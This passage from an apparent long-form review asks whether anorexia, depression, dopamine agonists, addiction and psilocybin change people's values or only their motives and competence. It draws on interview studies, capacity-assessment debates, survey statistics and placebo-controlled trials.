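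Two of the women provide more direct evidence that an old value survived. They did not want to recover at that point, but they had agreed to treatment out of concern for their parents, who were distressed by their illness.

The Hastings Center's *Study of Women with Anorexia Nervosa Finds Inner Conflicts* (2011) describes interviews by the same researchers, apparently with the same 29 women. Almost all of the women brought up a real or "authentic" self without being asked about authenticity, and many saw anorexia as separate from it.

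Patients may share the general tendency to believe that everyone has a good true self. If so, this way of talking is weak evidence of the values they held while ill. Therapists also encourage it. In *Experiences of externalisation in recovery from Anorexia Nervosa*, a participant who had explored her values to separate herself from the illness said that "anorexic values are not my values". She may have rediscovered what she always cared about, or decided during therapy what to care about from then on, and either could help her recover.

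Some patients see anorexia as part of who they are. Of ten women with long-standing anorexia who discussed their identity in *How and why does the disease progress*, five identified with the illness and five rejected any personal connection to it. In *Key features of illness and treatment experiences in longstanding anorexia nervosa*, a participant who now helps others with eating disorders said of the illness and her recovering self that "both are equally me".

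It is also unclear what a recovered patient's original values would be. Anorexia usually begins in adolescence, and half of Tan's participants were 17 or younger. Someone who falls ill at 14 and recovers at 22 has no earlier set of adult values to return to. *Rethinking crossover and recovery in eating disorders* describes recovery as a renegotiation between different parts of the self. For these patients, the illness may have affected how their values formed, whether or not it also replaced values they already had.

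### Whether thinness is a new value

Thinness is much narrower than any value in Schwartz's circle, and looks more like a concrete goal that could serve one of them. In *How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values*, Mulkerrin, Bamford and Serpell (2016) interviewed eight female patients. *The Egosyntonic Nature of Anorexia*, a review that discusses their findings, reports that the fit was mixed. A woman who has always pushed herself towards perfection may see the illness as another way of doing so, even as it makes her neglect her friends, her career or her religion. Her basic values might then be much the same as before, and she would be mistaken about how to live by them. This explanation works less well if she would knowingly die for thinness. Death would prevent her from achieving anything else, so she would be treating thinness as an end in itself.

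Hope, Tan and colleagues (2013), in *Agency, ambivalence and authenticity*, argue that anxiety can dominate a patient's beliefs, so that her real reasons for a decision differ from the ones she gives. A patient who is terrified of eating, for instance, may make sense of her terror by saying that thinness matters most to her. The resulting conflict can make her preferences unstable. Harcarik and colleagues quote a patient in hospital who badly wanted to accept the food her mother had brought, but when the moment came, her hands shook and she could not do it.

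Jaworska's test for whether a person values something is whether they would think it a mistake to stop caring about it. This helps to separate these cases. A patient who longs to be rid of her fear does not value thinness in this sense, just as a person with an addiction may not value the drug, but a patient who would be horrified to stop caring about thinness does seem to value it. The interviews describe patients of both kinds, and many who alternate between the two attitudes, but the researchers did not estimate how common each is.

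### The proposal to count pathological values

Tan and her colleagues suggested that patients with anorexia may lack capacity because of "pathological values", roughly meaning values that come from a mental disorder. On this view, a woman who refuses treatment because thinness matters more to her than life may be unable to make the decision, even if she passes all four parts of the usual test of capacity.

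The main objection is that this would let doctors overrule people whose values are merely unpopular. Evans, in *Medical Paternalism, Anorexia Nervosa, and the Problem of Pathological Values*, compares a patient with anorexia to a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion. Both may be legally competent adults with long-held convictions about what is worth dying for that are central to how they see themselves. Doctors generally respect the Witness's refusal.

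Defenders of the proposal can reply that the Witness's values come from a religion and the patient's from an illness. But doctors then need a way to tell which values come from an illness. If their only evidence is that the patient has anorexia and is refusing treatment, they have assumed what they needed to show. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* discusses this charge of circular reasoning. There may be better evidence, such as a patient's own statement in a calmer period that she does not want the illness to decide for her. Even so, coming from an illness does not automatically discredit a value. Schizophrenia led Simon Champ to revise his values, and that would be a poor reason to ignore the new ones.

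To avoid judging patients' values, Harcarik and colleagues propose that doctors assess the ability to value, which has four components: having values, having access to them, reasoning with them about what to do, and acting on the result. A patient who changes her mind every hour because she is torn between two sets of priorities has trouble with the reasoning. The patient whose hands shook had trouble acting on the result. To protect people with unusual values, Harcarik and colleagues would find someone incapable only if the impairment was substantial and some dysfunction of the mind or brain explained it.

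Harcarik and colleagues test their account on people with body integrity identity disorder, who feel that a healthy limb is not part of them and want a surgeon to remove it. Such a person may have thought carefully about the decision and may reasonably expect relief from years of distress. They conclude that this person's ability to value is intact, even if the wish seems strange to the doctor.

The same reasoning seems to apply to a patient who has ranked thinness above life for years, feels little conflict about it and acts accordingly. The proposal handles ambivalent patients well, but it would probably find that this patient has capacity, because she has values, uses them and follows through. Hers is also the case that prompted talk of pathological values. Freyenhagen and O'Shea argue in *Hidden Substance* that neutral accounts of autonomy have this problem in general, since they wrongly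 count people as autonomous when a disorder has affected their ability to evaluate things. Harcarik and colleagues describe a bolder alternative by the philosopher Jennifer Hawkins, who would let doctors find a patient incapable if there was good evidence that the patient was making a serious mistake about their own good, and if they had a condition known to make such mistakes more likely. This would cover the settled patient, but only because it allows doctors to judge whether her decision is good for her.

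Before adding any criterion, the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum, who helped develop the MacCAT-T, wants evidence that it would identify impaired patients without misclassifying unimpaired ones, and that different assessors would reach the same conclusion. Harcarik and colleagues accept that nobody has this evidence for the ability to value.

Doctors may already be taking values into account inconsistently. Takimoto (2022), in *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, gave an invented case to 223 doctors who treat eating disorders. In Japan, 23 per cent thought that patients with anorexia lack capacity, compared with 32 per cent in the United Kingdom and 35 per cent in the United States. The doctors who thought this gave more weight to pathological values than their colleagues did. English judges have tended to emphasise lost control instead. *Problems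 of Control* cites a ruling that a patient lacked capacity because her fear of weight gain "overpowers all other thoughts". The judge could therefore treat her refusal as a failure of competence without having to say that her values were wrong.

### Severe and enduring anorexia

Patients who stay ill for many years provide the best test of whether anorexia changes values, because their priorities last long enough to count as values. Van Elburg and colleagues describe an invented but typical patient, Emma, who is 39 and has been ill since she was 15. She does not want to die but cannot change how she eats, which they call "want but cannot". If most long-term patients are like Emma, even very long illness mainly damages their ability to act on what they want.

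Elzakkers and colleagues' follow-up partly supports this. Women with diminished capacity kept making poor decisions over two years, even after the researchers adjusted for depression, the physical severity of the illness and difficulty identifying feelings. Their appreciation also stayed weaker when their physical condition improved. This suggests a lasting problem with decision-making that starvation and low mood do not fully explain. But most of the women had full capacity, and for them impaired decision-making is a less plausible reason for refusing treatment.

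Evans doubts that the values of chronically ill patients are easy to change. If a therapist discusses these values in order to change them, Evans considers it a form of manipulation, but if the therapist has no such aim, there is little reason to expect the patient to give them up. But slow change is still possible. Slides by the barristers at Doughty Street Chambers cite a study that followed patients for 22 years, by which time 62.8 per cent had recovered, including about half of those who had still been ill after nine years. The figures measure recovery from the illness, not when or whether patients' values changed, but they are a strong reason not to assume that a patient's present priorities are permanent.

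This matters in the dispute over "terminal anorexia", a proposed category for patients who might receive palliative care instead of further attempts at a cure. Jefferson, in *‘Terminal Anorexia’, treatment refusal and decision making capacity*, argues that the label creates false certainty about how the illness will develop. Jefferson also finds a conflict in the proposal, which stresses the effects of starvation but treats the patients' refusals as competent. The philosopher Aleksy Tarasenko-Struc raises the opposite problem, that forcing treatment on patients who do have capacity breaks a principle doctors follow elsewhere. He argues that three attempts to justify the exception all fail. The women Tan interviewed were less troubled by forced treatment. They cared more about trusting the people treating them than about having a free choice, and some experienced firm pressure from people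 they trusted as care.

### Losing a value, losing motivation and losing hope

Depression can produce the same change in behavior in several ways. Suppose a depressed man stops going to his daughter's concerts. He may no longer endorse the value that led him to go, and say consistently that her music doesn't matter to him anymore. Or he may still endorse the value but no longer be moved by it, like the retired teacher who was ashamed of staying in her chair. Or he may badly want his daughter to enjoy the evening but be convinced that his presence would ruin it. In that case he has kept both the value and the motive, but has a false belief about what he can achieve.

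Harcarik and colleagues make a similar distinction for severely depressed patients who refuse treatment. Some may not care at all what happens, and refuse only because doing nothing is easier. Others may still have values but be unable to draw on them because the feelings that normally accompany them are missing. Harcarik and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may find it very difficult to tell the two apart. It may help to ask patients what they would want if they recovered. If the father would want to be at his daughter's next concert provided he felt well and knew she would be glad to see him, he has probably not stopped valuing her music.

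Shame and disappointment also suggest that a person still holds a value. In an earlier study, Ulrich Stangier and colleagues found that depressed patients saw a wider gap than healthy people between their values and how far they lived up to them. If the patients had stopped caring, we would expect the gap to shrink, since they would have less to live up to. The result fits better with people who keep their standards and think they are failing to meet them. It does not rule out that some patients lose particular values, or that the most apathetic patients lose nearly all of them.

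Capacity tests are not much help here, because a patient who can explain the options and say "no" may pass even if nothing matters to them. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* reports that most of 35 inpatients with moderate or severe depression did well on the MacCAT-T. Appreciation was the ability most often impaired, and doctors judged only one patient unable to consent to drug treatment.

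### Outpatients compared with the general population

In *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders*, Arens, Christoffel and Stangier (2022) gave Schwartz's 21-item questionnaire to 209 outpatients at a clinic in Frankfurt before they began treatment. Sixty-seven had depressive disorders, 66 had anxiety and related disorders, 44 had stress and adjustment disorders, and the other 32 mostly had personality disorders. The researchers compared the patients with 209 people of similar age and sex from the German part of the European Social Survey. The scores below are centred on each person's own average.

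| Value | Outpatients | General population |
|---|---|---|
| Power | −0.7 | −1.2 |
| Achievement | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Hedonism | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Tradition and conformity | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Stimulation | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Security | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Self-direction | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Universalism | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Benevolence | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The groups showed small to medium differences on the first four rows, including about 0.6 SD for power, 0.4 for achievement and 0.3 for hedonism. They did not differ significantly in benevolence, universalism or self-direction, and both put benevolence first. The diagnostic groups did not differ significantly from one another in their priorities either, so the results give no evidence of anything distinctive about depression.

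Arens and colleagues state that patients cared more about tradition and conformity, but their averages show that patients cared less about them, as does their later analysis of which values best distinguished the two groups. This weakens their interpretation that patients turn to values that promise safety and control. Of the five values they place in that category (power, achievement, security, tradition and conformity), only power and achievement were higher among the patients.

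Some of the differences may come from how people answered. The patients filled in the questionnaire alone at a computer, while the survey respondents spoke to an interviewer, and it is easier to admit to a computer that you want money and authority. A person who can no longer enjoy anything may also say that a fun-loving character is "not like me", even if they want to be like that again. As in Ben's case, centred scores would also hide a general loss of concern.

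Even perfectly measured differences would not show that anyone's values had changed, because nobody measured the patients' values before they became ill. People who care a lot about success and status may be more likely to become depressed or anxious when they fall short. Alternatively, people who already feel helpless may come to want more power. Illness would have changed people's values only in the second case, but a comparison made at one point in time would look the same in both.

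## Dopamine drugs and addiction

Researchers who study depression or anorexia seldom know what a patient valued before falling ill. A drug's effects are easier to study, because doctors know when a patient started taking it and can stop it to see what changes. Some people with Parkinson's disease, a brain disorder that causes tremor, stiffness and slow movement, begin to gamble, shop, overeat or seek sex compulsively after they start taking dopamine agonists. Doctors call these behaviours impulse control disorders.

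*Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* (2019) describes Ms. A, a conscientious woman with no history of serious gambling who developed Parkinson's disease at around 50. Some months after she started the agonist pramipexole, her occasional casino trips became longer and more frequent, and she began spending more than the $40 she allowed herself. She asked her neurologist whether the drug could cause compulsive behaviour, and the neurologist said no. Over the next two years, as her dose rose, she lost $1 million, some of it from her family's business. She also gained 40 pounds from eating junk food. She knew she was doing harm but could not stop, and felt as if someone had programmed her to gamble.

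When she became suicidal, the neurologist told her to stop taking pramipexole. Within two weeks she felt like her usual self and the urges had gone. She later tried a similar drug, ropinirole, and behaved in much the same way until she stopped taking it. Because the behaviour appeared on both drugs, coincidence is unlikely.

### How common the disorders are

The largest survey, DOMINION, covered 3,090 people in the United States and Canada who were taking medication for Parkinson's disease. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* says that researchers randomly selected clinic patients and interviewed them about their current behaviour. They found at least one impulse control disorder in 13.6 per cent: compulsive buying in 5.7 per cent, gambling in 5.0, binge eating in 4.3 and compulsive sexual behaviour in 3.5. The overall rate was 17.1 per cent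 among patients taking a dopamine agonist and 6.9 per cent among the rest. Boehringer Ingelheim, which sells the agonist pramipexole, funded the survey, according to the medical news site MDedge, but had no obvious reason to exaggerate the risk.

Corvol and colleagues (2018), in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, followed 411 patients for up to five years. Among the 306 who had no impulse control disorder at the start, they estimated that 46.1 per cent developed one within five years. The estimate was 51.5 per cent for those who had ever taken a dopamine agonist and 12.4 per cent for those who never had.

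These figures are much higher than DOMINION's partly because they count everyone who developed a disorder at any point, even if they later recovered. The proportion with a disorder at a given time rose from 19.7 to 32.8 per cent over the five years. This is still higher than in DOMINION, perhaps partly because 87 per cent of Corvol's patients had taken an agonist at some point. DOMINION's percentages imply that only about two thirds of its patients were taking one when interviewed.

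Neither study assigned the drugs at random, so the patients who received agonists may already have differed from the others. But Corvol and colleagues found more disorders among patients who took higher doses or had taken the drugs for longer, and the disorders gradually resolved after patients stopped. The drugs are also linked to these disorders in people without Parkinson's disease. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders*, which covers research published up to June 2026, finds that people who take agonists for pituitary tumours have 2.4 times the odds of an impulse control disorder. In *The Effect of Dopaminergic Medication on Impulse Control and Compulsive Behaviour* (2026), Wolfschlag, Espa and colleagues report that the drugs make healthy rats more impulsive.

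Corvol estimates that nearly half of people who take an agonist go five years without developing a disorder. The risk is higher for younger patients, people with a personal or family history of gambling or alcohol problems, and people who have always sought novelty. For some of them, the drug may exaggerate something they already cared about, as mania seems to have done for Jamison.

Reducing the dose usually helps, although few trials have tested this. In one trial described by Wolfschlag and colleagues, patients took a different drug, selegiline, so that they could take less of their agonist. The disorder disappeared in a third of them and became milder in another half. In another trial, patients replaced the agonist with levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. They became less impulsive on average, but several got worse. Stopping an agonist can cause panic, depression and drug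 cravings. Ms. A's movement problems have been harder to control since she stopped taking hers.

### From the receptor to the urge

Parkinson's disease destroys nerve cells that supply dopamine to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Early in the disease, the upper striatum, which helps control movement, loses much more dopamine than the lower, or ventral, striatum, which helps motivate people to pursue rewards. A drug dose large enough to restore movement may therefore overstimulate the ventral striatum. Pramipexole and ropinirole mainly activate D2 and D3 dopamine receptors, and the ventral striatum is especially rich in D3.

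In vulnerable people, this stimulation seems to make the dopamine system overreact to cues that predict a reward, such as the sound of a slot machine. *Cue-induced striatal dopamine release in Parkinson's disease-associated impulsive-compulsive behaviours* (2011) reports brain scans of 11 patients with compulsive behaviours and seven without, all of whom had been given levodopa. The scans used raclopride, a tracer that competes with dopamine for receptors, so less binding implies more dopamine. Pictures of rewards reduced binding in the ventral striatum by 16.3 per cent in the compulsive patients and 5.8 per cent in the others. With neutral pictures, the groups did not differ. The sample was very small, but the result suggests that these patients release too much dopamine when something reminds them of a reward, rather than having too much all the time.

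The cue then holds the person's attention and produces an urge to act. Agonists also seem to affect learning. Before treatment, people with Parkinson's disease learn normally from punishments but poorly from rewards, and agonists reverse this pattern. A gambler who learns more from a win than from several losses will tend to keep playing. This is a loss of competence in addition to the stronger urge.

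Tavapadon, a new drug for Parkinson's disease, may help to test this account. It activates D1 and D5 receptors instead of D2 and D3, and American regulators approved it in September 2026 (Ciccone, 2026, *FDA Approves Tavapadon for the Treatment of Parkinson Disease*). If D2 and D3 are mainly responsible, patients who take tavapadon should develop fewer compulsions. But D1 receptors may also contribute, since rodents showed less of this kind of behaviour when researchers disrupted D1 signalling between the prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum.

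### Wanting without liking

*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), by the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, argues that dopamine produces "wanting", the pull that a reward and its cues exert on a person, but not liking, the pleasure the reward gives. In Robinson and Berridge's early experiments, rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in their striatum never ate voluntarily, but still licked their lips when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. In another study, people who used cocaine kept pressing a button that delivered a dose too small to feel, while insisting that both available buttons gave them only placebo.

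Ms. A's eating fits the distinction between wanting and liking well, because she felt driven to eat even after she had stopped enjoying her favourite dishes. Her gambling fits it less well, because she felt euphoric in the casino. Wanting and liking also rose together in *Neural response to visual sexual cues in dopamine treatment-linked hypersexuality* (Politis, Loane and colleagues, 2013), where 12 patients with compulsive sexual behaviour reported more desire and more pleasure when shown sexual images than 12 patients without it. These findings are compatible with Robinson and Berridge's theory, which holds only that wanting grows out of proportion to liking.

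Valuing something is different from wanting or liking it. A woman can crave slot machines and enjoy playing them, yet think gambling is a stupid way to spend her family's money.

### The unwilling addict

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a man who hates being addicted to a drug. The man wants both to take the drug and to abstain, but he wants the desire to abstain to determine what he does. When he gives in, he acts on a desire he disowns. Frankfurt contrasted this unwilling addict with a willing one, who has the same craving but approves of it and would try to restore it if it faded.

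Ms. A resembles the unwilling addict. She thought her gambling was wrong at the time and sought help for it. Her motives had changed, but apparently not the values she endorsed. The published account appeared years later, after she had gone bankrupt, and people have good reason to disown conduct that ruined them, so it calls for some caution. However, her early question to the neurologist shows that she was already worried before most of the damage was done.

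Other patients recognise that something is wrong. *Recognition, management, and patient perspectives of impulsive-compulsive disorders in Parkinson's disease* (2025), by Wolfschlag, Cedergren Weber and colleagues, surveyed patients in southern Sweden whose compulsive behaviour had begun or worsened during treatment. Of the 43 patients included, 24 had noticed for themselves that the change might be linked to their medication. About half had told clinic staff about it, although staff had asked only six of them. The researchers sent out 170 questionnaires, and people who saw their behaviour as a problem were probably more likely to reply.

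### Patients who see no problem

Some patients do not fit the simple explanation that Ms. A's case suggests, that the drugs change motives and leave values alone. Scanferla and Djamshidian (2026) point out in *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease* that many patients lack insight and do not consider their behaviour a problem. Howard Weiss, a neurologist in Baltimore who found impulse control disorders in 23 of 165 patients, told MDedge that patients tend to deny or play down what they do.

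Denial could mean several things. A man who hides his gambling because he is ashamed of it still holds the standard he is breaking. Another man may sincerely see no problem because he falsely believes he will win his money back, which is a failure of competence. *Characteristics of behavioural addiction in Parkinson's disease patients* provides some evidence for this kind of mistake. Of 32 patients who described compulsive behaviour, 29 had at least one psychological feature of drug addiction, and the most common were positive expectations and illusory beliefs about the behaviour.

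It is also unclear how often patients lack insight. In an earlier Swiss study of 64 patients and their carers, the patients reported less compulsive sexual behaviour than their carers did. Staubo, Størset and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson’s disease*, gave similar questionnaires to 42 pairs in Norway and Sweden and found no consistent tendency for patients to report less. Three patients scored above the threshold for compulsive sexual behaviour on their own answers but below it on their carers' answers. These patients may have been hiding the behaviour from their families, but they admitted it to the researchers. Agreement between patients and carers does not prove that patients have good insight, because both can miss a problem.

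The easy answer works least well for a patient who knows all the facts and still defends the behaviour. Suppose a man who has been faithful for thirty years starts paying for sex while taking ropinirole, and tells his wife that he has finally stopped being repressed. He is like Frankfurt's willing addict. If he said this for only a week, we might dismiss it as we would an opinion held only during mania. But people often take agonists for years (Staubo's patients had typically taken them for more than four), and there is good reason to count a view he affirms consistently for that long as one of his values.

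The drug may well have caused his new outlook, but that does not show that he doesn't really hold it, as his wife might argue. People sometimes go on endorsing changes that began with a drug such as psilocybin. If he stopped taking ropinirole and was horrified by what he had done, we would know that his new value had depended on the drug, but not whether his old value had survived while he was taking it or had disappeared and returned.

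Refusing to give up the drug is weaker evidence of a new value than defending the behaviour. A patient who can walk only with an agonist has a strong reason to keep taking it, even if he hates its other effects. To find out how many patients change their values, researchers could give them Schwartz's questionnaire before they start an agonist, while they take it and after they stop.

### What people with addictions want

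Some patients with Parkinson's disease become addicted to the medication itself. They take far more levodopa than their doctors prescribe, sometimes visiting several neurologists to get it, but they do not seem to like it more than other patients do. *Parkinson's disease under dopamine replacement therapy as a human framework*, a 2026 review, considers this condition closer to ordinary drug addiction than compulsive gambling or shopping is.

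Robinson and Berridge think that drugs such as cocaine and heroin sensitise the dopamine system in a similar way. The effect can last for years, which would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal has ended, often despite a sincere desire to quit. In the 2015 US National Health Interview Survey, 68 per cent of adult smokers said they wanted to quit and 55 per cent had tried to in the past year, but only about 7 per cent had recently succeeded. The attempts are better evidence of a desire to quit than what smokers told an interviewer, since saying it takes little effort. But the survey did not measure how smokers ranked values such as security or benevolence, and roughly a third did not say they wanted to quit.

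Frankfurt's unwilling addict is clear that he wants to resist the drug even as he gives in, but real people with addictions may be less consistent. Robinson and Berridge argue that an intense craving distorts how people choose rather than forcing them to act against their choice, so they may resist many times and then decide to take the drug. A woman who resolves every morning to stop drinking may sincerely think every evening that one more night will do no harm. There is more reason to treat her morning judgement as an expression of her values if she also holds it whenever she is calm, but her evening judgement is not simply a desire she disowns.

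Addiction does not destroy general competence either. Robinson and Berridge note that addicted people often show great ingenuity in finding money, locating a dealer and negotiating a purchase, so they may plan well even if they are bad at restraining the craving. Robinson and Berridge accept that drugs can also impair judgement and self-control, but consider the strength of the craving the main problem.

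Most people with addictions eventually recover. Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) estimated from a survey of about 43,000 American adults that 84 per cent of people who become dependent on nicotine eventually stop being dependent on it. The estimates were 91 per cent for alcohol, 97 per cent for cannabis and 99 per cent for cocaine. Half of those dependent on cocaine had stopped within about five years, compared with 14 years for alcohol and 26 for nicotine. The recovery percentages are probably too high, because the survey relied on people's memories and missed those who had died or were in prison.

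Such high rates of recovery would be surprising if addiction permanently replaced people's values with devotion to the drug. They are weaker evidence about whether the old values survived throughout the addiction. The sociologist Lee Robins found that only about 12 per cent of American soldiers who had been addicted to heroin in Vietnam became addicted again within three years of coming home. Those who stayed off the drug may have returned to what they had always cared about, but they had also left the places and people that triggered their cravings.

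Age also makes it harder to tell whether people who stop using drugs have changed their values. Robinson and Berridge note that many people who misuse drugs in their late teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties. Over the same years of life, people in the German panels came to care less about novelty and more about family life, whether or not they used drugs. A man who gives up cocaine when his daughter is born may be acting on a value he held throughout his addiction, or on one he has just acquired. Researchers could start to tell these apart by asking people during their addiction what matters to them, then checking years later whether those who stopped did so for those reasons.

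## Psilocybin, MDMA and antidepressants

Ms. A disowned the desires that pramipexole gave her, but people who take psychedelics often say the drugs improved their priorities. Psychedelics, such as LSD and the mushroom compound psilocybin, alter perception and mood for several hours, mainly by stimulating the serotonin 2A receptor. Some people interviewed for *The phenomenology of psilocybin* said the drug had strengthened values they already held, such as a focus on relationships. Others described larger changes, and one had moved towards veganism.

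If someone still affirms a new priority a year later, it counts as one of their endorsed values. It is much harder to show that the drug caused the change, or that the change extends beyond what the person says.

### Openness

The best-known evidence that psilocybin has lasting effects is a rise in openness, a personality trait. *Mystical experiences occasioned by the hallucinogen psilocybin* (MacLean, Johnson and Griffiths, 2011) combined two double-blind studies of 52 people in total, who had never taken a hallucinogen before. Each participant took a high dose in one session and a placebo, a stimulant or lower doses of psilocybin in others. One to two months after the high dose, their openness had risen by 2.8 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. Thirty of them had received a placebo, the stimulant or a very low dose in their first session, and their openness did not change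 significantly after that session.

The whole increase came from the 30 people who had a "complete mystical experience" on the high dose, defined as scoring at least 60 per cent on each of six scales, including unity and sacredness. Their openness rose by 5.7 points and was still 4.2 points above its original level after about 16 months. Among the rest, it fell by 1.2 points at first and ended 0.3 points below its original level. Averaged over both groups, the gain at 16 months was only about 2.3 points. Openness normally falls by about one point per decade, so a lasting rise of four points would be large. But researchers can't randomly assign people to have a mystical experience, and those who have one may differ from those who don't.

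Openness is also a personality trait rather than a value. It covers imagination, curiosity and appreciation of art, and only one of its six parts, which includes tolerance of other people's lifestyles, is close to a value. The participants were unusual too, since 90 per cent regularly took part in religious or spiritual activities. According to *Long-lasting subjective effects of LSD in normal subjects*, staff in the earlier of the two studies told volunteers beforehand that psilocybin could increase their awareness and insight.

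Later results are mixed. *Effects of Ayahuasca on Personality* cites an uncontrolled study in which openness was higher six months after psilocybin, but also a placebo-controlled trial by the same researchers that found no effect after one month. *Predictors of the Effectiveness of Psychedelics in Treating Depression* describes a trial with 59 depressed patients in which openness rose slightly more with the ordinary antidepressant escitalopram than with psilocybin. Both groups also received psychological support, and that support or the patients' recovery may have made them more open.

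### Political attitudes and connection to nature

In the 1960s, many people believed that psychedelics turned users against authority. Lyons and Carhart-Harris (2018) reported some support for this belief in *Increased nature relatedness and decreased authoritarian political views after psilocybin*. They gave two doses of psilocybin to seven patients with severe depression and compared them with seven untreated healthy people. Over a follow-up of 7 to 12 months, the patients became less authoritarian and felt more connected to nature. However, the study was very small, the patients all knew what they were taking, and people recovering from depression may feel more connected to most things.

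In *Effects of psychedelic use on authoritarian attitudes revisited*, Simonsson, Lyons and colleagues (2026) tested the political claim again in three larger groups. Participants rated statements such as "Schools should teach children to obey authority" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Among people already planning to take a psychedelic, the average was 1.87 beforehand and 1.79 both two weeks later (269 people) and four weeks later (180). Twenty-eight healthy volunteers took a tiny dose of psilocybin and, a month later, a full one. Their average was 2.09 just before the full dose and 1.96 four weeks after it. In the trial with 59 depressed patients, scores fell over six weeks by 0.03 with psilocybin and 0.06 with escitalopram. None of these changes was statistically significant.

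The new studies are better evidence than the original one, but they do not rule out a modest effect. Most participants scored low on authoritarianism at the start, so their scores had little room to fall. The studies provide almost no evidence about how psilocybin would affect someone who started with a score as high as 4.

The evidence that psychedelics increase connection to nature is also weak. *From Egoism to Ecoism* cites a survey in which more frequent users of psychedelics felt more connected to nature, but they may have loved nature before they first took a drug. *Effects of DMT on mental health outcomes in healthy volunteers* tested another psychedelic and found no change in connection to nature that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

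### Beliefs about mind and reality

In *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021) asked people who planned to attend a psychedelic ceremony about beliefs such as whether the mind is purely physical. The main comparison over time used data from 122 of the 866 respondents. They had moved away from physicalism by 0.33 SD after four weeks and 0.46 SD after six months. The change after six months was larger, at 0.73 SD, among the 53 who were taking a psychedelic for the first time.

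The survey had no comparison group, so Timmermann and colleagues also used the trial of 59 depressed patients. Beliefs shifted by 0.45 SD with psilocybin and 0.2 SD with escitalopram. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.041) only because the researchers used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the direction they predicted. An ordinary two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.08.

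Other people at the ceremony may have influenced these beliefs. Participants who felt more emotionally in tune with the group changed their beliefs more, and the strength of this link depended on how inclined they were to conform to their peers. Psychedelics also make people more suggestible, so someone who takes one among people who believe in a spirit world may adopt that belief partly from them.

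A larger survey found almost no change in religious belief. Nayak, White and colleagues (2024), in *Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but do not Change Atheist-Believer Status*, followed 657 people who planned to take psilocybin, mostly outside ceremonies. The share of non-believers was 24.4 per cent beforehand and 25.4 per cent two to three months afterwards, while the share who believed in God or some higher power went from 46.1 to 46.6 per cent. Agreement that the mind is purely physical did not change significantly either. The survey also had no comparison group, and 7,989 people had enrolled, so those who stayed may not be typical. Most had used psychedelics before, so the survey would not have detected any conversion that happened then.

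Participants did become more inclined to think other things are conscious. On a scale from −3 to 3, average agreement that some insects are conscious rose from 0.85 to 1.38 among the 255 people who answered this question every time. The new belief might change how they act even if their values stay the same. For example, a man who has always objected to cruelty might stop killing wasps because he now thinks they can suffer.

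### A placebo-controlled test of values

The most direct test comes from Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*. They randomly assigned 89 healthy people to 25 mg of psilocybin, 10 mg, or a starch placebo. Participants then rated how much various concerns had changed since the session, from −2 (strongly decreased) to 2 (strongly increased). The averages after 85 days were:

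| Concern | 25 mg | 10 mg | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appreciation for life | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Concern for others | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Self-acceptance | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| Spirituality | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Social and planetary values | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Religiousness | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| Worldly achievement | −0.09 | −0.24 | 0.01 |

Both doses significantly increased the first four concerns compared with placebo. Concern with worldly achievement fell significantly only at 10 mg. This pattern fits Schwartz's circle, where concern for others is opposite achievement. *Psychedelic unselfing*, a review that uses Schwartz's theory, finds mostly similar shifts in earlier studies, towards nature and other people and away from financial success.

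But on the questionnaire, participants rated how much they thought they had changed. The same trial also measured empathy, social responsibility, openness and the other personality traits before and after, and found no significant difference between the groups on any of them. If people had come to care much more about others, we would expect some sign of it on the empathy scale. With about 30 people in each group, the trial could have missed a small change, but the contrast suggests that many participants overestimated how much they had changed.

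### How a study can find change that did not happen

Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues think participants very likely knew whether they had taken psilocybin. Researchers call it functional unblinding when a drug's effects reveal who received it in a trial designed to conceal this. In another trial, 79 per cent of the placebo group correctly guessed after the first session that they had received the placebo, according to *Psilocybin in Neuropsychiatric Disorders*. *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* cites a review of 112 randomised psychedelic trials, fewer than a third of which checked whether the blinding had worked.

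Suppose that psilocybin has no effect on concern for others, but everyone in a trial has heard that it makes people kinder. Participants who hallucinate can tell they took it, and they report an average increase of 0.5 in their concern for others. Those given an inert placebo feel nothing, guess that they didn't get psilocybin, and report an increase of 0.1. The groups would differ by 0.4 even though nobody had become more concerned for others. Researchers could make a better comparison by replacing the placebo with another drug that has obvious effects, and by asking participants beforehand what they expect and afterwards which drug they think they took.

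Expectation might also change people's values, not just their answers. A woman who expects psilocybin to make her a better daughter might call her mother the next day, enjoy the conversation and keep calling. If she is still calling a year later, she has changed, even if the drug's chemistry contributed little. *Causal Inference in Studies with Functional Unmasking* separates the hopes people bring to a trial from the expectations they form after treatment, and those later expectations may be part of how the treatment works.

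Self-selection is another problem. *Learning from boundlessness* recruited 90 people with an advertisement that asked, "Have you experienced significant and long-lasting changes from psychedelics?" Such a sample can show what changes people report, but not how common they are. An older study followed 247 people for ten years after they took LSD and found positive personality changes only in the 23 per cent who used it again (*Sustained effects of single doses of classical psychedelics in humans*). Repeated use may have changed them, or people who liked the drug's effects may have been more likely to take it again.

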